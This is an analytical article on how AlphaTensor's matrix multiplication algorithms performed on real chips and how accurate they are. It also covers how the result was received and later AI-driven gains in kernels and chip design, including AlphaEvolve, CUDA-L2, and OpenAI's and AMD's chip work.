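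DeepMind measured a speed-up of 8.5% for AlphaTensor's algorithm in 32-bit arithmetic, well short of the ideal 22%. The ideal figure assumes that the chip always runs at peak speed and that small block products are as efficient as one large product. It also assumes that the program reads each input block only once, however many sums it appears in, which is probably the least realistic assumption for compiled JAX code. If the program instead made a separate pass for each of Strassen-square's sums and reread the blocks each time, it would move 530 blocks instead of 195, the additions would take 9.9 ms, and the speed-up would fall to about 10%. DeepMind measured 4.3% for Strassen-square, so repeated reading could account for most of the shortfall. AlphaTensor's algorithm did better, which would be expected if XLA merged more of its additions into other steps.

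On the Tensor Cores, the same repeated reading would make Strassen-square take about a third longer than standard multiplication at this size, and the two would break even only at a size of around 20,000. This estimate is based on peak speeds, and no published test of DeepMind's tuned algorithms on the V100's Tensor Cores is available to check it. Still, it suggests that DeepMind's choice of 32-bit arithmetic made a large difference to its V100 result.

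Zhu and colleagues tested FalconGEMM on the H20, which has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed. That suits these algorithms. They list the H20's peak speed as 148 trillion operations per second in bfloat16 and its memory bandwidth as 4 TB per second, so F/β is 74, close to the V100's value in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested the A100 only in 32-bit arithmetic, though standard multiplication would have been harder to beat in 16-bit.

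Careful programming can produce gains on other recent chips. *Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels* (Jangda, 2026) presented SubCuber, a compiler that chooses which steps of a Strassen-like algorithm to merge for a given GPU and matrix size. Jangda, who works at Microsoft Research, tested it on the A100 and the newer H200 in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. It was up to 12% faster than Nvidia's libraries with one level of recursion and up to 22% faster with two, compared with at most 8% and 16% for earlier implementations. These are best cases, so they can't be compared directly with FalconGEMM's averages, but they show how much the programming matters when the underlying algorithm stays much the same.

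### Rounding errors

A library could reject a faster algorithm because its answers are less accurate. Fast algorithms build large intermediate sums and then cancel most of them, but the rounding errors in those sums don't cancel. The stability factor measures the potential for this error. Each product that contributes to a block of the result is given a score, which is the number of blocks in its A sum times the number in its B sum. Coefficients other than 1 and −1 count in proportion to their size. The stability factor is the highest total score for any block of the result.

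In Strassen's algorithm, the top-left block uses m₁, m₄, m₅ and m₇, which contribute 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12. Strassen-square applies the algorithm twice, which squares this to 144. Standard multiplication on a 4 × 4 grid scores only 4, because each block of the result is a sum of four simple products.

The error bound also contains a prefactor, which grows with the length of the sums. It is 24 for Strassen-square and ranges from 23 to 39 for the 49-product algorithms that AlphaTensor found without a speed reward. One of these has a prefactor of 23 and a stability factor of 136, so its error bound is slightly better than Strassen-square's even though DeepMind didn't reward accuracy. The highest stability factor, 1,046, is about seven times Strassen-square's, so an algorithm with that factor could lose nearly three more binary digits of accuracy in the worst case. Typical errors are much smaller,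 but bfloat16 has only eight significant binary digits.

The stability factors of the speed-tuned algorithms are unpublished and could fall inside or outside this range. Fawzi and colleagues suggested numerical stability as a goal for future searches. A reward for stability would be easy to add, because a program can compute the stability factor from the coefficients without running the algorithm on a chip.

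Implementation also affects accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that FalconGEMM's relative error was about 17% lower than that of DeepMind's JAX code across various matrix sizes. They attribute this to the JAX code rounding intermediate products to a shorter format before storing them, while FalconGEMM combines them on the chip at higher precision. This is a modest improvement over another fast implementation. Libraries need a comparison with standard multiplication, but Zhu and colleagues give no figure for one. They also don't report whether the rounding changed the quality of the three models' output.

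### Adoption in standard libraries

There is no public evidence that cuBLAS, XLA or any other standard library has adopted the algorithms DeepMind published in 2022, and the available descriptions suggest that they have not. In June 2026, Jangda described cuBLAS and CUTLASS, Nvidia's open collection of matrix routines, as optimized versions of the ordinary cubic method. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues wrote of the "absence in production-level Deep Learning" of fast matrix multiplication algorithms in general, including Strassen's. Their paper is fairly good evidence about cuBLAS, whose source code is not public, because two of its authors were Nvidia employees. The evidence on XLA is weaker. Google could use such algorithms internally without announcing it, though DeepMind would have had an obvious reason to publicize that.

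Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of efficient implementations, and their results support them. But a general-purpose library also has to work when memory is nearly full, and its users expect consistent accuracy. An algorithm that needs extra memory, rounds differently and is faster only above a certain matrix size is an awkward default, even if it's 10% faster on those matrices. It fits more easily into specialized software such as FalconGEMM, which can check the matrix shape and the chip before using it. The clearest practical use of AlphaTensor's factorizations so far is as a catalogue from which other programs choose.

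## How the result was read, and later AI work on computing speed

When Fawzi and colleagues announced AlphaTensor, they described its algorithms as 10–20% faster than those commonly used on the same hardware. This is a fair description because the usual routines on both chips perform standard multiplication. They presented the chip results mainly as evidence that AlphaTensor could optimize for almost any goal, and suggested energy use as another goal. But they also wrote that its algorithms could make computing "significantly more efficient" in fields such as computer graphics and neural network training.

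Some early praise went much further. The podcaster Lex Fridman saw early steps towards AI inventing ideas worthy of a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal. His post is reproduced in *Matrix Multiplication as Tensor Decomposition*, a blog article on the mathematics behind AlphaTensor.

People who work on matrix software were less impressed. *Matrix multiply breakthrough, AlphaTensor (could also do for other algorithms)* is a 2022 discussion on the forum of the Julia programming language. It opens with the suggestion that AlphaTensor had made existing libraries outdated, even for tiny matrices. Another participant replied that the new algorithms don't help with small matrices of ordinary numbers, and that the gain for large ones was about 11%, compared with 7% for Strassen's method. These figures match DeepMind's V100 results at size 10,240. The same participant thought libraries would keep ignoring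 such methods because they need extra memory, but then pointed to a 2016 paper arguing that a library could reuse memory it already sets aside.

Another forum participant suspected that AlphaTensor had only found an arrangement of JAX operations that XLA compiled better. This criticism is close to DeepMind's own explanation of the speed-up. A third participant had used Strassen's algorithm on a single core of an AMD server processor and gained 10% at size 480 and 20% at size 1,920, both much smaller than the sizes DeepMind tested. On the BLIS mailing list, Brown also put AlphaTensor only a few per cent ahead of Strassen.

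At least one early summary mistook the headline figure for a gain over Strassen's algorithm. *Article Review*, a blog post from the week after the announcement, avoids this mistake but puts the gain over Strassen-square at roughly 3–10%. The upper end is too high, since the gain was 2–5% in DeepMind's main results and just under 7% in the best of its further TPU tests.

Some readers in 2022 took a more favourable view, giving less weight to the gain of a few per cent than to how DeepMind had obtained it. Strassen's method had been known for half a century, and the main obstacle to using it was the engineering work of adapting it to each chip and matrix size. If a machine could do that work, special code might be worth producing for every large training run. These readers also cautioned that losing even one bit of accuracy could outweigh a gain of 8%.

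### The argument that AI speeds up AI

AlphaTensor also seemed to support the larger claim that AI had begun to improve the computing it depends on. *Article Review* explains that training consists largely of matrix multiplication, so if AI finds a faster way to multiply matrices, the next AI can be more capable and find further improvements. The post accepts this reasoning in principle but rejects it for AlphaTensor, arguing that rounding errors would probably keep the algorithms out of use and that speeding up one step by 10–20% would not make AI much smarter.

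The claim depends on whether AI found the improvement, whether it beats the best alternative, whether anyone uses it, and how much of the total work it affects.

AlphaTensor found its factorizations without being given any earlier algorithms, although much of the speed-up came from Strassen's idea. DeepMind didn't test the factorizations against hand-tuned Strassen code, and no standard library seems to use them.

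The effect on a whole program is simple to calculate. If a program spends a fraction f of its running time on a step, and that step gets a speed-up of s, then

$$\text{fraction of total time saved}=f\cdot\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

At size 8,192 on the V100, AlphaTensor's algorithm ran 8.5% faster, which saves 7.8% of the time spent on matrix products of that size. A program that spends half its time on them would finish 3.9% sooner, or 1.9% sooner if it already used Strassen-square. Both figures assume 32-bit arithmetic and large square matrices, conditions that few neural networks meet. DeepMind timed only the products themselves and did not measure what share of a program's running time they take up.

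### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini kernel

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025), a system that did reach production. It uses Google's Gemini language models to improve computer code. The models receive an existing program and propose changes, usually as pairs of old and new lines. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, scores it automatically and stores it in a database, from which it picks earlier attempts to show the models in the next round.

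One of its tasks was to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. The kernel works through large matrices in tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory. The size of the tiles doesn't change the number of multiplications, but it strongly affects how much data the chip has to fetch. To compute a t × t tile of the result, the chip needs t full rows of A and t full columns of B. For matrices of size N, that adds up to

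$$\left(\frac{N}{t}\right)^2\cdot 2tN=\frac{2N^3}{t}$$

entries, if nothing stays in fast memory from one tile to the next. At size 8,192, tiles of 256 require the chip to fetch about 4.3 billion entries, and tiles of 512 half as many.

Larger tiles aren't always better, because they may not fit in the fast memory or suit the dimensions of the multiplier grid. They also compete for space with other operations that the compiler has fused into the kernel. The best tile size therefore depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers can either test many tile sizes for each new shape, which interrupts their colleagues' work, or write a rule that picks a good size for any shape, which is difficult. AlphaEvolve's task was to improve such a rule.

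Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the people who used the kernel. AlphaEvolve tuned the rule on half of them by timing it on real TPUs, and the team kept the other half to test the rule on new shapes. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Google put the new rule into production. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same two percentages. Novikov and colleagues write that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering work, but the announcement gives weeks instead of months.

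These two percentages suggest that the kernel took up about 5% of Gemini's training time. A 23% speed-up saves 0.23/1.23 = 18.7% of the kernel's running time, and if that saving equals 1% of all training time, the kernel's share was 1/18.7 = 5.3%. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Alexander Novikov speaks of improving the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%. If he meant that the time itself fell by 23%, the share was about 4%. Rounding adds more uncertainty than this ambiguity does, because the reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the share between about 2% and 8%. The calculation also assumes that the 23% is an average weighted by the time spent on each shape, but it may be a plain average over shapes.

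Matrix products dominated the training process, but this kernel took only about 5% of training time, so it probably handled only some of them. Further tuning of the kernel could shorten training by at most about 5%.

This is a much better case of AI speeding up AI than AlphaTensor's. The language models wrote a rule that replaced the one Google's engineers were using and shortened the training of the same family of models. However, Novikov and colleagues don't report how close the new rule came to the best tile size for each shape, which an exhaustive search could have shown.

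AlphaEvolve also found a new scoring rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, which had sat idle because, for example, a machine had run out of memory while it still had free processors. This percentage is smaller than the previous result's, but the rule applies much more widely, and the 0.7% is already a share of the whole fleet's resources.

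### From factorizations to kernel code

AlphaTensor could change only the coefficients of a factorization and left the rest to XLA, whereas AlphaEvolve can edit the code itself. Novikov and colleagues used it to rewrite the instructions XLA had generated for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. The kernel ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its input and processes its output ran 15% faster. The test used a model that Google runs on GPUs at scale, but the team doesn't report how much faster the whole model became.

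Editing code offers many more ways to save time, including reordering memory accesses and changing when each operation runs. Unlike a factorization, though, edited code isn't guaranteed to be correct. Changing tile sizes doesn't create this risk, because it doesn't affect which products the kernel computes. For FlashAttention, AlphaEvolve compared every new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

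Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L2*, went a step further and trained a language model to write whole matrix multiplication kernels for Nvidia's A100, the successor to the V100. They first trained it on about 1,000 kernels from existing libraries, then rewarded it for speed on many kinds of operation, and finally on matrix multiplication alone. The reward for a kernel was

$$r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{t^{\,i}_{\text{ref}}}{t^{\,i}_{\text{custom}}}-\alpha\,\text{diff}^{\,i}\right]-\beta L.$$

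The ratio compares the running times of a reference kernel and the new one in test run i, much as DeepMind compared Strassen-square with AlphaTensor's candidates. The term diff is the largest error in the output, measured against a 32-bit calculation on a CPU, and L is the length of the code. AlphaTensor's reward had no term for errors. The model also received measurements of memory traffic and of how busy the chip's units were, whereas AlphaTensor received only running times.

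Su and colleagues tested 1,000 matrix shapes, using every combination of ten values from 64 to 16,384 for each of the three dimensions. They used 16-bit arithmetic on the Tensor Cores, the kind of arithmetic that neural networks normally use and that DeepMind left out of its V100 tests. The table gives the average speed-up over four ways of calling Nvidia's routines. One is PyTorch's standard function, and two use cuBLASLt, a version of cuBLAS that lets programmers choose among its algorithms.

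| Compared with | Runs back to back | Runs at random intervals | Shapes on which CUDA-L2 was faster, back to back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 22.0% | 28.7% | 902 |
| cuBLAS | 19.2% | 26.0% | 878 |
| cuBLASLt, recommended algorithm | 16.8% | 22.4% | 913 |
| cuBLASLt, fastest of up to 100 algorithms | 11.4% | 15.9% | 793 |

The gain ranges from 11.4% to 22.0%, depending on the baseline. The last row is the fairest comparison, because its baseline, like CUDA-L2, searches for the best kernel for each shape. CUDA-L2 was still faster on about four in five shapes, without reducing the number of multiplications. Its kernels use familiar programming techniques, chosen separately for each shape.

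These averages can't be compared with AlphaTensor's speed-ups. They give every shape equal weight, so a product of two 64 × 64 matrices counts as much as one that takes thousands of times as long. Only three of the 1,000 shapes are among the seven sizes DeepMind tested. The full set includes the shapes used in the layers of language models such as Llama and DeepSeek, but the speed-ups are for single products. The time a whole model would save depends on which shapes it uses most.

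The correctness test can also miss a loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues filled the matrices with zeros and ones and required an exact answer wherever the correct entry was below 2,048, because the 16-bit format represents every whole number up to that point. This reveals faulty logic, but a kernel that kept its running totals in 16 bits would also pass, even though it would be less accurate on ordinary data than one that used 32. The error term in the reward discourages such kernels but doesn't rule them out.

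### AI in chip design

A faster kernel makes better use of an existing chip. Language models have also begun to change chip designs by editing the code engineers use to describe a circuit, before other software turns that code into a layout of logic gates.

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to TPU design was a modest one. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in the matrix unit, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues note that software used later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs by May 2026, and one of its more counterintuitive circuits had gone into the next generation. Google DeepMind doesn't give the size of the gain.

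*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, released by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, describes changes that the company's models had made to Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models, and to designs by AMD. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, gives the details. Work on Jalapeño began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, which was an old model by the time the results appeared. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. Together, the changes reduced the logic area of the matrix unit by about 10% and that of the unit for simpler calculations by about 13%. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

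Designers could use the area freed by a smaller matrix unit to fit about 11% more multipliers into the same space, since 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. A smaller unit isn't necessarily faster without such a change. Even with the extra multipliers, the chip would gain less than 11% in speed whenever it had to wait for data from memory.

For AMD, OpenAI's models rewrote the code for important blocks of a flagship GPU that engineers had already optimized heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI estimated that the project did in under five months what would normally take about a year. AMD has included some of the changes in designs recently sent for manufacturing (also reported in webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration*, 2026) and is keeping others for later versions. Blocks of a future AMD processor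 improved by less than 10%.

The 14% is a maximum for individual blocks, but the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, omits the "up to" and applies the figure to the whole design. The figure is also not a speed-up, because a block can score better on the combined measure of power, performance and area by using less power or space without running faster. The improvement for the whole GPU, and for the AI models that will run on it, depends on how much of the chip these blocks make up. The AMD work is stronger on the other points: the models found the changes, the starting designs were hard to beat, and some of the results are going into products.

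### Was AlphaTensor a dead end?

Most of this later work does not use AlphaTensor's method. Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, writes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that DeepMind "has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end", because it had been unable to extend the system beyond matrix multiplication. He cites no source for the concession, and DeepMind doesn't seem to have made it publicly. DeepMind probably came closest in the 2025 announcement, where it acknowledged only that the system was narrow. It described AlphaTensor as specialized in matrix multiplication and noted that, for 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor had found improvements only in binary arithmetic.

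Davis's reason is also too broad. In 2024, DeepMind and outside collaborators presented AlphaTensor-Quantum, a version of AlphaTensor that simplifies circuits for quantum computers by factorizing a different kind of tensor.

His remark is better supported if it is about DeepMind's main line of research. Matej Balog, a leading researcher on AlphaTensor, went on to work on AlphaEvolve, which outperformed AlphaTensor at finding matrix multiplication algorithms, as Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reports. AlphaEvolve started with an ordinary program that adjusts coefficients continuously, and its language models rewrote the program until it found better factorizations, without playing TensorGame. It set new records for 14 sizes, including a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 products. Novikov and colleagues counted products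 in these experiments and did not time the new algorithms on a chip.

AlphaTensor's published factorizations have remained useful even as DeepMind moved on to other methods, since FalconGEMM still drew on them in 2026.
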